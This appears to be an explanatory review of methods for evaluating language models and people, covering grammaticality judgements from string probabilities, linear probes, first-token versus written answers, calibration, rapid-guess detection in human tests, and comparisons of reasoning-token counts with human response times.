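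Results from later models have strengthened that reply. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered every question correctly in nearly twice as many question families at its highest effort level as at its lowest, so more computation can help. But this is also a problem for Hu and Levy's own proposal, because if a model can reason its way to an answer that its immediate probabilities do not favour, those probabilities are not its whole competence either. Their more modest conclusion, that a wrong answer to a question about language is weak evidence that the model has not learned the rule, doesn't depend on the distinction.

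### The dispute over eighty sentences

A later exchange shows how much can depend on the method. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, was grammatically correct. They asked each question ten times, and only 57.2% of the answers were right.

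The models answered yes 74.7% of the time overall, and one of them, davinci-003, did so 89.1% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. On average, 1.84 out of ten repeated answers to a sentence differed from the model's usual answer to it.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reused the material. They wrote a counterpart for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical point, then compared the models' probabilities for the two sentences in each pair. The models now scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on every construction except one, in which clauses are nested inside other clauses and a missing verb is easy to overlook. People got only 47.1% of those sentences right.

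The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its counterpart, the more likely people were to accept it. For two of the models, the correlations between relative surprisal and acceptance were −0.74 and −0.67. Some of the "errors" in the original study may have been matters of taste, since 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key counted as wrong.

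Dentella and colleagues had also given people and models slightly different tasks, since people pressed one of two keys while the models could give open-ended replies. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions that people had received, the preference for "yes" disappeared in three of them. The older davinci-002 and davinci-003 still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

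In *Reply to Hu et al.*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the new analysis held people and models to different standards and so overestimated the models. A person can judge a sentence without seeing a counterpart. They argue that if probability measured grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no such cut-off should be expected. They write the probability of a sentence $s$ as

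$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(m)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(s \mid m, g)$$

where $m$ is a message that someone might want to express and $g$ is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make an error. A sentence can thus be improbable because it contains an error or because few people would want to say it. The older model GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because most texts are about a planet with one moon.

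The two sentences in a minimal pair express nearly the same message, so $P(m)$ largely cancels out and the error accounts for most of the difference in their probabilities. Between unrelated sentences, $P(m)$ doesn't cancel. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When all the sentences were pooled, however, the area under the curve (the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one) never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 means no separation. Adjusting for length and word frequency improved the separation somewhat, but not beyond 0.75.

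Each side is therefore right about a different claim. The probabilities support the claim that a model prefers the correct form of a given sentence, but not that it can sort sentences into good and bad ones, which is what people did in the experiment. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, a 2024 paper on the wider problem, warns of the reverse mistake, judging models by human standards without justifying them.

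Newer models have narrowed the gap that started the dispute. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* reports that 80.3% of ChatGPT-4's judgements were correct when it was asked directly, compared with 76.1% of people's. It did better than people on grammatical sentences but worse on ungrammatical ones, so some of the earlier bias towards answering "yes" may remain.

### Information that never reaches the probabilities

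A model's internal states can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than its probabilities can. Researchers test this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers inside the network after it processes a sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies in which a program had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They then tried the probes on sentences from linguists' tests.

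The probes beat sentence probability on the English grammar tests but did worse on pairs where both sentences were grammatical and one was implausible, which suggests they had picked up grammar more than meaning. Probes trained only on English also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the area under the curve for single Swedish sentences was 0.83 for the probe and 0.66 for probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability was slightly more accurate (86% against 84%), which fits the explanation of why comparing pairs works.

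Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found the same kind of separation in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their even simpler probe subtracts the average internal state for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then uses the difference to classify new sentences by which side of a dividing line they fall on. Other properties, such as plausibility, could not fully explain the result.

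A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it when it writes. Still, a poor result from sentence probabilities or from questions can't establish that a model lacks the knowledge.

### Progress below the threshold of a right answer

As a model learns, its token probabilities can also change before any of its answers do. This is why, in Qian and colleagues' comparison, the average probability of the correct option separated small models better than the number of right answers did. Developers would also like to use small models to predict a large model's benchmark score before paying to train it.

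The loss, the average negative log-probability of the next token in ordinary text, falls predictably as models grow, but multiple-choice scores are much harder to predict. Suppose four models of increasing size answer the Mars question, and a program scores the wording of each option. The figures are invented.

| Model | Probability of "carbon dioxide" | Probability of "nitrogen" | Other two options together | Share of "carbon dioxide" among the options | Mark |
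|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 25% | 0 |
| Second | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 20% | 0 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 21% | 0 |
| Largest | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 54% | 1 |

The probability of the right answer triples at each step, so its logarithm rises in a straight line and the last value is predictable from the first three. The right answer's share of the probability among the options barely changes and then jumps, because it also depends on the probability of nitrogen. The mark is zero for the first three values and one for the last. The pattern is harder to see in the share than in the log-probability, and harder still in the mark.

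In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found this loss of predictability in practice. They traced it to the sequence of calculations that turns log-probabilities into a score. Predicting accuracy also requires predicting how much probability a larger model will give to the specific wrong options. They examined how the probabilities of the correct and wrong options change together and think that such predictions may be possible.

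Forecasting only the probability of the right answer would avoid the difficulty and be more reliable, but it would leave out which answer a user receives. The rise from 0.01 to 0.09 in the table is real learning, yet someone who always receives the most probable option would get "nitrogen" from each of the first three models.

### Outputs too rare to sample

An output that occurs only once in a million replies can still matter, for instance when a company serves many millions of users. Sampling is a slow way to find such outputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing an output with probability $p$ at least once, an evaluator needs about $3/p$ replies, or three million in this case.

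With a downloadable model, the evaluator can calculate the probability of a particular text in a single pass, without generating anything. For example, the model might give "helium" a probability of 0.000001 as a complete answer to the Mars question. That figure is a lower limit on how often the mistake occurs, because the model might also write "It's helium" or explain at length that Mars has a helium atmosphere.

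A mixture of calculation and sampling gets closer to the real rate. The evaluator forces the model to start with an unusual token $f$, samples many replies from there, and weights the result by the probability of that start:

$$P(\text{output}) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(\text{output} \mid f)$$

In the experiment on solution openers described earlier, the twentieth most probable opener had an average probability of 0.000013. Suppose that an evaluator forces an opener this rare, and 20 of 100 replies then contain the output being tested for. This opener alone would lead to that output in 0.000013 × 0.20 = 0.0000026 of ordinary replies, or 2.6 per million. Ordinary sampling would need more than a million replies to have a good chance of finding one such case, while the evaluator generated only 100.

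The estimate holds only for the decoding method used to compute it. If the deployed program uses top-p sampling and the opener falls outside the threshold, the program never produces a reply that begins with it. A higher temperature would make the opener more frequent. The method can't be used on most closed models, because it requires access to the probabilities of unlikely tokens and control over how the reply begins.

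### When the first token and the written answer disagree

First-token scoring would be harmless if models always wrote the answer that their most probable letter stands for. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether six instruction-tuned models do this: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral. They used MMLU and 414 questions on public issues from American opinion surveys, and presented each question with its options in ten different orders. They trained a classifier to label the written replies to the opinion questions, and it agreed with human annotators 99% of the time.

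On those questions, the first token and the written reply disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 and 13.3% for the largest. The table shows the results on MMLU, where each question has a right answer. The last row comes from a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Different answers | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
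| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Accuracy alone would have hidden most of the disagreement between the two methods. They recorded different answers from Llama 2 7B on half of the questions, but its scores differ by only six points, because two different answers can both be wrong and each method is sometimes right when the other is wrong. The score for written replies also has some error, as the follow-up reports 43.1% for Llama 2 7B where the first paper reports 41.0%.

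Part of the cause is that Gemma usually started its reply by repeating the word "Answer:" and Llama 2 always started with a space, so the letter was not where the program looked for it. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore read the probabilities one or two positions later for these models. This made the answers taken from the probabilities slightly more stable when the wording or the order of the options changed, but the written replies were still more stable.

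The prompt can also affect the first token more than the full reply. When Wang, Ma and colleagues gave the models a made-up example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time. When the prompt instead had no example and an instruction to start with a single letter, the method recorded C 32.1% of the time. With the example in the prompt, the model's written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

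Refusals account for much of the remaining disagreement. Llama 2 7B declined to answer up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, but a program that compares the probabilities of the options will usually record an opinion anyway. Even on MMLU, the same model refused every question in the moral scenarios section, so its written replies scored zero there, while the first-token method still produced a letter for each question.

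That letter may be reasonable evidence of which option the model would favour if forced to choose. It is not evidence that a user who asks the question will receive that opinion, or any opinion. An article that reports a chatbot's political views from first-token scores uses evidence about a forced choice to support a claim about what users will be told.

All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The table suggests that the problem shrinks as models get better at following format instructions. However, reading the text doesn't fully solve the problem. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) had people label replies from a range of models, including Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC, 3% of the replies matched no single option. On the harder MMLU-Pro,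 22% did not, including refusals and replies that named several options.

### Scoring a model before it has reasoned

First-token scoring has a different problem with models that reason before answering. The first token of their reply usually begins the reasoning, like the openers that Kim and No studied, and a model can put nearly all its probability on one such word.

Suppose that after the Mars question a model gives such openers a combined probability of 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is split among the four letters, with 0.00005 for A, 0.00003 for B, and 0.00001 each for C and D. If the program rescales these to add up to 1, A gets 50% and B gets 30%. The model then appears to favour nitrogen, but on the basis of only one ten-thousandth of the total probability. The same model might answer "carbon dioxide" every time after writing a few lines about Mars.

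An evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" so that most of the probability falls on the letters, but the score then describes a model that has to answer at once. The model's usual probability of giving an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might write first. The forced answer covers only the case with no reasoning, which is rare for a reasoning model. This may make little difference for a fact such as the main gas on Mars, but for a problem with several steps, the immediate answer can be close to a guess. Kelly and colleagues scored written answers rather than token probabilities, but the gap of nearly 29 points they found between Gemini 3.6 Flash with and without reasoning suggests how large the effect could be.

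Reading the letter's probability after the reasoning avoids this but introduces another error. Suppose that in 70% of its reasoning passages, a model correctly recalls the atmosphere of Mars and then gives B a probability of 0.99. In the other 30%, it confuses Mars with Earth and gives B 0.02. The model's overall chance of answering B is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.70. An evaluator who reads the probability after one passage will see either 0.99 or 0.02, which measures how strongly the model favors B after that particular passage. To estimate the 0.70, the evaluator has to let the model reason many times.

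### Confidence and calibration

Users can treat an answer's probability as the chance that it is right only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the planets. On 60 of them, it gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9, and 45 of those answers are right, or 75%. On the other 40, it gives its choice 0.6, and 24 are right, which is exactly 60%. The model is overconfident in the first group and well calibrated in the second. A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

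$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here the expected calibration error is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09. A model can have a low calibration error even if it answers few questions correctly. If it gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 and picks one at random, it is right a quarter of the time and so is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help a user decide which answers to trust.

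Published findings about calibration contradict each other. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found OpenAI's GPT models well calibrated in this sense and another that found the opposite. Calibration also depends on the kind of model, because training after pretraining (to follow instructions, or to earn rewards for good answers) can change the probabilities a great deal.

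Kim and No compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B on school arithmetic. The base model spread its probability over several ways to open a solution, and the less probable openers led to correct solutions less often. The tuned model put nearly all its probability on one opener, although the others led to correct solutions almost as often, so probability at that position was no longer a guide to correctness.

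One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of every token in a successful solution, including the opener. The most common opener appears in the largest number of successful solutions, so its probability rises the most, even if it contributed nothing to their success. In another experiment, the researchers saw the top opener's probability rise steadily during such training, but the comparison of the two Gemma versions can't show which stage of training was responsible.

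Lovering and colleagues tested a different kind of calibration, in which the text implies the right probabilities. In one example, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to supply the colour he picks. The probability of "red" should be just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

The full test had three parts: marbles, short stories with the same structure (for example, lightning strikes one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars), and numbers drawn at random from a range. The researchers used eight downloadable models in base and instruction-tuned versions, plus four OpenAI models. They first checked how much probability went to the listed options, and they added up the probabilities of common spellings such as "red" and "Red".

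Instruction tuning helped on this first measure. Gemma 2 9B gave the two colours a combined probability of 0.39 before tuning and 0.99 afterwards. But the tuned models put too much probability on one option, and some did worse than simple rules that ignored part of the information. Their errors also followed patterns unrelated to the marbles. GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour mentioned first, and Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the one mentioned second.

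The 99.7% is the probability that the model writes "red", not its estimate of the odds. The same model might well give the correct fraction, 99/197, if asked. The 99.7% is arguably not even an error, since guessing "red" every time is the best way to be right as often as possible. That argument is somewhat weaker here because the researchers told the tuned models to match their outputs to the numbers.

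The alternative is to ask the model how sure it is and apply the same calculation to the number it gives. An examiner can do this with closed models and with people, and so compare the two. But the evidence that Lovering and colleagues review is discouraging. One finding is that models have difficulty expressing their internal uncertainty in words, and another is that training with rewards pushes them towards phrases like "I am certain" and away from "maybe". Hu and Levy cite a similar result for older chatbots, whose expressions of confidence and doubt were a poor guide to whether they were right. Before using either measure, an evaluator should check it on the same model version, with questions of the same kind whose answers are known.

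### From a probability to a claim

In the first example, a model gave B (carbon dioxide) a probability of 0.47 and A (nitrogen) 0.38. Read straight after the question, these probabilities support the claim that the model's distribution slightly favours carbon dioxide over nitrogen in this prompt, before any reasoning. A linguist studying what a network has learned, or a developer comparing two stages of training, may not need to claim more than that, and no sample of replies would establish it as precisely.

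A claim about what users will receive needs evidence beyond token probabilities. Users might get B every time under greedy decoding, but nitrogen in more than a third of replies at a temperature of 1. A model that reasons first might almost always answer correctly, and one with strict safety training might refuse a question on a more sensitive subject. To find out, the evaluator has to collect replies under the conditions in which people use the model and count the refusals among them.

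## Response time in people, running time and reasoning length in models

A computer can easily time every answer on a test, but the times are hard to interpret. A pupil who takes a minute over the Mars question may find it difficult, be considering each gas carefully, or be distracted. Sideridis and Alahmadi (2022) point out in *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* that quick answers are ambiguous too, since they can come from excellent knowledge or from a lack of effort.

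### Separating the person from the question

Some people work faster than others and some questions take longer to read, so 33 seconds can be quick for one person on one question and slow for another. The standard way to separate these influences comes from van der Linden, in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*. The model uses the logarithm of the time, because a few very slow answers would otherwise dominate the analysis:

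$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_j - \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the time in seconds that person $i$ takes on question $j$, $\beta_j$ is the question's time demand, $\tau_i$ is the person's speed, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_j$.

Suppose the Mars question comes with a page of measurements to read, which gives it a time demand of 4.0. For a person with a speed of 0.5, the expected log time is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, and $e^{3.5}$ is about 33 seconds. Someone of average speed, which the model sets at 0, would typically need 55 seconds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, about two thirds of the faster person's times on such questions fall between 22 and 49 seconds.

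Subtracting on a logarithmic scale means dividing on the ordinary one, so a person with a speed of 0.5 needs about 61% of the average person's time on every question. They would take about three seconds on a question that takes the average person five seconds, and about three minutes on one that takes five minutes.

The model describes only times. To connect them with right and wrong answers, van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, keeps a separate model for each and joins the two at a second level. The model for answers might be

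$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the person's ability, $b_j$ reflects the question's difficulty and $a_j$ sets how strongly ability affects the result. The second level describes how ability and speed correlate among people, and how difficulty and time demand correlate among questions.

Response times can improve the estimate of a person's ability if ability and speed are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, a person whose speed is one standard deviation above average has an expected ability half a standard deviation above average, before anyone marks their answers. Knowing the speed also removes a quarter of the variance in the estimate (0.5² = 0.25).

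The correlation between speed and ability can also be negative. Guo, Luo and Yu (2020), in *A Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff Hierarchical Model Based on Cognitive Experiment*, analysed 320 people's answers to Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. The correlation was −0.74, so people with higher ability generally worked more slowly.

The relation between speed and ability on a single test can depend on when in the session people take it. Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, studied German students who took a test of computer skills. Among supervised students, the strongest and the weakest worked faster than those in the middle when the test came early in the session, but the strongest worked more slowly than the weakest when it came later. An examiner who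 gives extra credit for speed without checking this relation may reward the wrong people.

The joint model also makes an assumption that often fails. It assumes that, once ability and speed are known, an unusually slow answer is as likely to be right as an unusually fast one. Bolsinova and Molenaar (2018), in *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy*, tested this by measuring how far each time departed from the expected one:

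$$z_{ij} = \frac{\ln T_{ij} - (\beta_j - \tau_i)}{\sigma_j}$$

For the person with an expected time of 33 seconds, an answer after 10 seconds has a $z$ of −3.0 and an answer after 90 seconds has a $z$ of 2.5. On most questions of an educational test, accuracy depended on $z$, but not in a straight line. Bolsinova and Molenaar explain that very fast answers may be guesses and so rarely right, while very slow ones may come from a laborious method that makes mistakes more likely. An analysis that allows only a straight line can miss both effects because they cancel each other out.

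### Trading speed for accuracy

A person's speed on a test is partly a choice. Most people can slow down and make fewer errors, or hurry and make more, which psychologists call the *speed–accuracy trade-off*. In experiments that control how long people have, accuracy typically follows a curve that Guo and colleagues write as

$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\varphi(t-\delta)}\right), \qquad t > \delta$$

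where $d'$ is a measure of accuracy that is zero at chance, $\lambda$ is the highest level the person can reach with unlimited time, $\delta$ is the time before accuracy rises above chance, and $\varphi$ sets how quickly it rises. With invented values of 5 seconds for $\delta$ and 0.1 for $\varphi$, a person reaches 63% of their maximum after 15 seconds, 86% after 25 and 95% after 35.

Two pupils with identical curves will get different scores if one usually stops after 15 seconds and the other after 35. An experimenter can prevent this by giving everyone the same deadline or a signal to answer. Most examinations limit only the total time and let pupils divide it as they like, so the score reflects a pupil's willingness to take time as well as ability.

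Guo and colleagues built the curve into the joint model, so that extra time raises a person's chance of success only up to a limit set by ability. In an earlier model, someone with very little ability could become almost certain to solve a hard question by spending long enough on it. The new version fitted the Raven answers better than two older models did, though this comparison used a single data set.

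### Flagging answers that came too fast

Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, argue that it is naive to assume full effort from everyone when a test has no consequences for the people taking it. Some of them click on an answer before they could have read the question. Examiners call this a *rapid guess*, and a common procedure for finding such answers has five steps:

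1. Record the time from the moment the question appears until the person last selects an answer.
2. Calculate the average time for each question.
3. Set the threshold at 10% of that average, or at 10 seconds if 10% would be more.
4. Flag every answer that came faster than the threshold.
5. Count the flagged answers as wrong, or treat those questions as if the person had never seen them.

If people take an average of 12 seconds to answer the Mars question, the threshold is 1.2 seconds. A person who picks B after 0.9 seconds is correct, but their answer is poor evidence that they know the gas. For a question that takes 130 seconds on average, the threshold would be 13 seconds, but the cap lowers it to 10.

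Deribo and colleagues chose the 10% rule because it seldom flags a real attempt as a guess, although it misses some guesses. No time threshold can separate guesses from real attempts if people who know the answer can respond as fast as people who haven't read the question.

The fifth step can affect the score more than the threshold does. Suppose a student answers 30 questions and the rule flags six. The student got one of those six right and 18 of the other 24. The score is 63% if the examiner ignores the flags. Counting the flagged answers as wrong lowers it to 60% and assumes that the student would have failed all six. Dropping those questions raises it to 75% and assumes that the student would have done as well on them as on the rest.

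Deribo and colleagues compared these treatments using data from 5,109 students, most of whom took the test at home. The thresholds ranged from 1.8 to 5.2 seconds. Of the supervised students, 0.6% gave any rapid guesses, compared with 6.6% of those at home. The researchers calculated how much the response times improved the precision of the ability estimates for the students at home.

| Treatment of rapid guesses | Gain in precision, test taken early | Gain in precision, test taken later |
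|---|---|---|
| Left in | 37% | 43% |
| Treated as never asked | 18% | 28% |
| Counted as wrong | 17% | 11% |

Response times looked most useful when guesses were left in the data, probably because people who rush through a test tend to score low. This creates a relation between speed and measured ability that has little to do with how fast anyone solves problems, so the higher precision doesn't make the ability estimates more valid.

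Among the students at home, the relation between test scores and later grades was statistically significant only when rapid guesses counted as wrong. This is weak support for counting them as wrong, because the margins of error overlapped widely, the researchers had to estimate more than half of the grades from other information, and the test explained less than 0.3% of the variation in grades however rapid guesses were scored.

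The label "rapid guesser" can affect a person's ability estimate more than all their answers do. Sideridis and Alahmadi simulated a seven-question test in which one test-taker got five answers right. If the person had made an effort, their estimated ability was 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% chance of solving a question of medium difficulty. If they had been guessing rapidly throughout, the estimate was −1.1, which corresponds to 25%, the chance rate with four options.

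That second estimate would be the same whatever the person had answered. But someone guessing blindly among four options gets five or more right out of seven only about 1.3% of the time, so the answers are evidence against the label. In another example from the study, a real test-taker got three answers right out of six, and the estimate moved only from −0.9 to −1.1.

### What a model's running time measures

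A language model's running time has several parts, most of which the examiner can't see. The request may wait for a free server, the model has to process the prompt and write its reply token by token, and any tools it calls take time as well. In simplified form,

$$T = T_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{n}{v} + T_{\text{tools}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model writes, including reasoning tokens, and $v$ is the number it writes per second. A reply of 600 tokens takes 12 seconds to write at 50 tokens per second and 3 seconds at 200. The text and the score can be exactly the same.

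*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) measured time and accuracy on 500 questions about company finances. The models could search a financial database, and the study tested each one in a basic mode and with more reasoning.

| Model | Median time, basic | Median time, more reasoning | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.9 s | 31.2 s | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6 s | 25.0 s | 81.8% | 86.0% |
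| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.2 s | 25.5 s | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9 s | 44.5 s | 86.6% | 90.6% |

With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Gemini took 19 seconds longer. GPT-5.2 took three times as long in its reasoning mode as in its basic mode, although no model's total token use rose by more than about 20%. Each model ran in its own company's software and made its own database searches, so the times are for whole systems rather than the models alone.

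A few extreme replies can also distort an average. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which compares four model families on 400 questions about eye health, reports that the small open model OSS-20b took up to 462 seconds and 22,309 tokens for a reply. A single 462-second reply adds more than a second to the average over 400 questions but hardly affects the median.

Even within one model, running time is an unreliable sign of a right answer. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six systems on multiple-choice questions about oral and facial surgery. Four were faster on the questions they got right, and the other two showed no difference. OpenAI's o3, one of the four, took a median of 2.0 seconds for right answers and 2.5 for wrong ones. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, neither running time nor the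 number of tokens predicted whether the model's first diagnosis was right.

Response time in seconds matters when someone is waiting for the answer. Suppose a spoken assistant has to reply within three seconds. Model A is right 90% of the time but replies in time to only 60% of questions, while model B is right 80% of the time and replies in time to 98%. Model A can answer at most 60% of questions both correctly and on time. Model B answers at least 78% correctly and on time, even if all its late replies would have been right. Model B is therefore better for this use, as long as the evaluator measured the times on the equipment and under the load that users will experience.

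Running time also matters because it is connected to cost. *Exstill* (2026) describes the effort settings of current models as a trade of more tokens and waiting time for a better answer. In the reasoning runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined, reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the money spent on generated text. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next level up. The gains in accuracy from such increases were small.

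### Reasoning tokens and human response times

A model's running time depends on its hardware, so de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) timed people but counted reasoning tokens for models (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). Their paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covers seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles with coloured grids. DeepSeek-R1 tended to use more reasoning tokens on the problems that took people longer.

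*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between people's response times and the number of tokens models generated averaged 0.57 for individual problems of the same kind. When de Varda and colleagues compared the averages for whole tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven data points, one for each task. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

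Part of such a correlation may come from the length of the questions. A long question takes people longer to read, and a model may write more about it simply because it contains more details. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, dealt with this by using a *partial correlation*, which removes what length can explain. If $x$ is the number of tokens, $y$ the human time and $z$ the length of the question, it is

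$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose tokens and time correlate at 0.60, tokens and length at 0.50, and time and length at 0.67. The partial correlation between tokens and time, controlling for length, is then 0.41, about a third lower than 0.60.

In Arthur's problems, people choose the best explanation of an event. In one of them, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act." People had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or, correctly, his phone had rung during a performance. Arthur chose such problems because their form doesn't show how hard they are. A model might recognise a difficult type of logic puzzle and write more for that reason alone.

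The experiment used 160 problems, and each of the 120 participants answered 40. Problem length alone correlated with human time at 0.67. After Arthur removed the effect of length, the correlations between token count and human time for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was instructed to work step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, which did not differ statistically significantly from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33.

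These figures come from one greedy reply per problem. Averaging 25 sampled replies raised the correlation for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55. Much of the gain may come from the averaging, since a single reply can run on for thousands of tokens by accident, just as one participant can lose concentration. Temperature also affected the correlation, which was only 0.22 with 25 replies at a temperature of 2.

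Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, extended the comparison to questions without a right answer. In the experiment, 1,854 Americans each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts were similar in length, and Davidson corrected for the small remaining differences.

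Pairs of posts are harder to judge when both contain the same slur, because the wording is no longer enough to decide between them. People took 31% longer on these pairs than on the others, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. For individual decisions, however, the correlation between a person's response time and a model's token count was at most 0.19.

The three studies look more consistent once it is clear what each correlation compares.

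| Study | What one data point stands for | Correlation of tokens with human time |
|---|---|---|
| de Varda and colleagues | A problem, compared with others of its kind | 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the task |
| de Varda and colleagues | The average of a whole task | 0.97 |
| Arthur | A problem, with its length removed | 0.23 to 0.55, depending on the model |
| Davidson | One decision by one person | 0.15 to 0.19 |
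| Davidson | The average for a combination of slurs | 0.85 to 0.93 |

Averages correlate more strongly because they cancel out noise, such as a participant reading slowly or getting distracted. To check that this was not an effect of averaging alone, Davidson sorted the pairs into random groups of the same size. The correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, and rose only when the pairs in a group shared something that affected their difficulty. Token counts can therefore show which kinds of question people find hard, but they are a poor guide to how long one person will take to answer one question.

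Noise in the human times also limits how high a correlation can be. Arthur estimated that 86% of the variation in the average times was repeatable. GPT-OSS-120B accounted for 30% of the variation that remained after correcting for length, or 35% of what any predictor could explain.

### Similar effort, different processes

Such a correlation can arise even if people and models solve problems in entirely different ways. Hu and Wang cite the psychologist Marin Dujmović, who compares people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer over a longer journey, but only the bird flaps its wings. De Varda and colleagues have replied that their claim concerns how effort is distributed over problems and doesn't require people and models to follow the same steps.

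Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that reasoning tokens reflect effort. If they did, a model should do worse with fewer of them. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B six of the original tasks under five conditions, including one with no written reasoning. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. The researchers suggest that models have seen longer worked solutions for harder problems during training and reproduce that pattern.

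Unlike removing the reasoning, varying the effort setting is a weak test. Hu and Wang found that the setting hardly changed the number of tokens on arithmetic problems, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to change. The same objection applies to their main result. Across tasks, tokens and human times correlated at about 0.89 at low, medium and high effort, as one would expect if the model wrote nearly the same amount each time.

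Hu and Wang's comparison of easy and hard sums is more informative. Vankov and colleagues had found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as much for one-digit as for two-digit additions, but they used only 12 problems. Hu and Wang used 168 arithmetic problems and found that models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, for example when a sum had three numbers instead of two. The 48 comparisons are the same 16 repeated at three effort levels, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 48 independent comparisons. The result is still difficult to explain if the models write the same amount whatever the problem.

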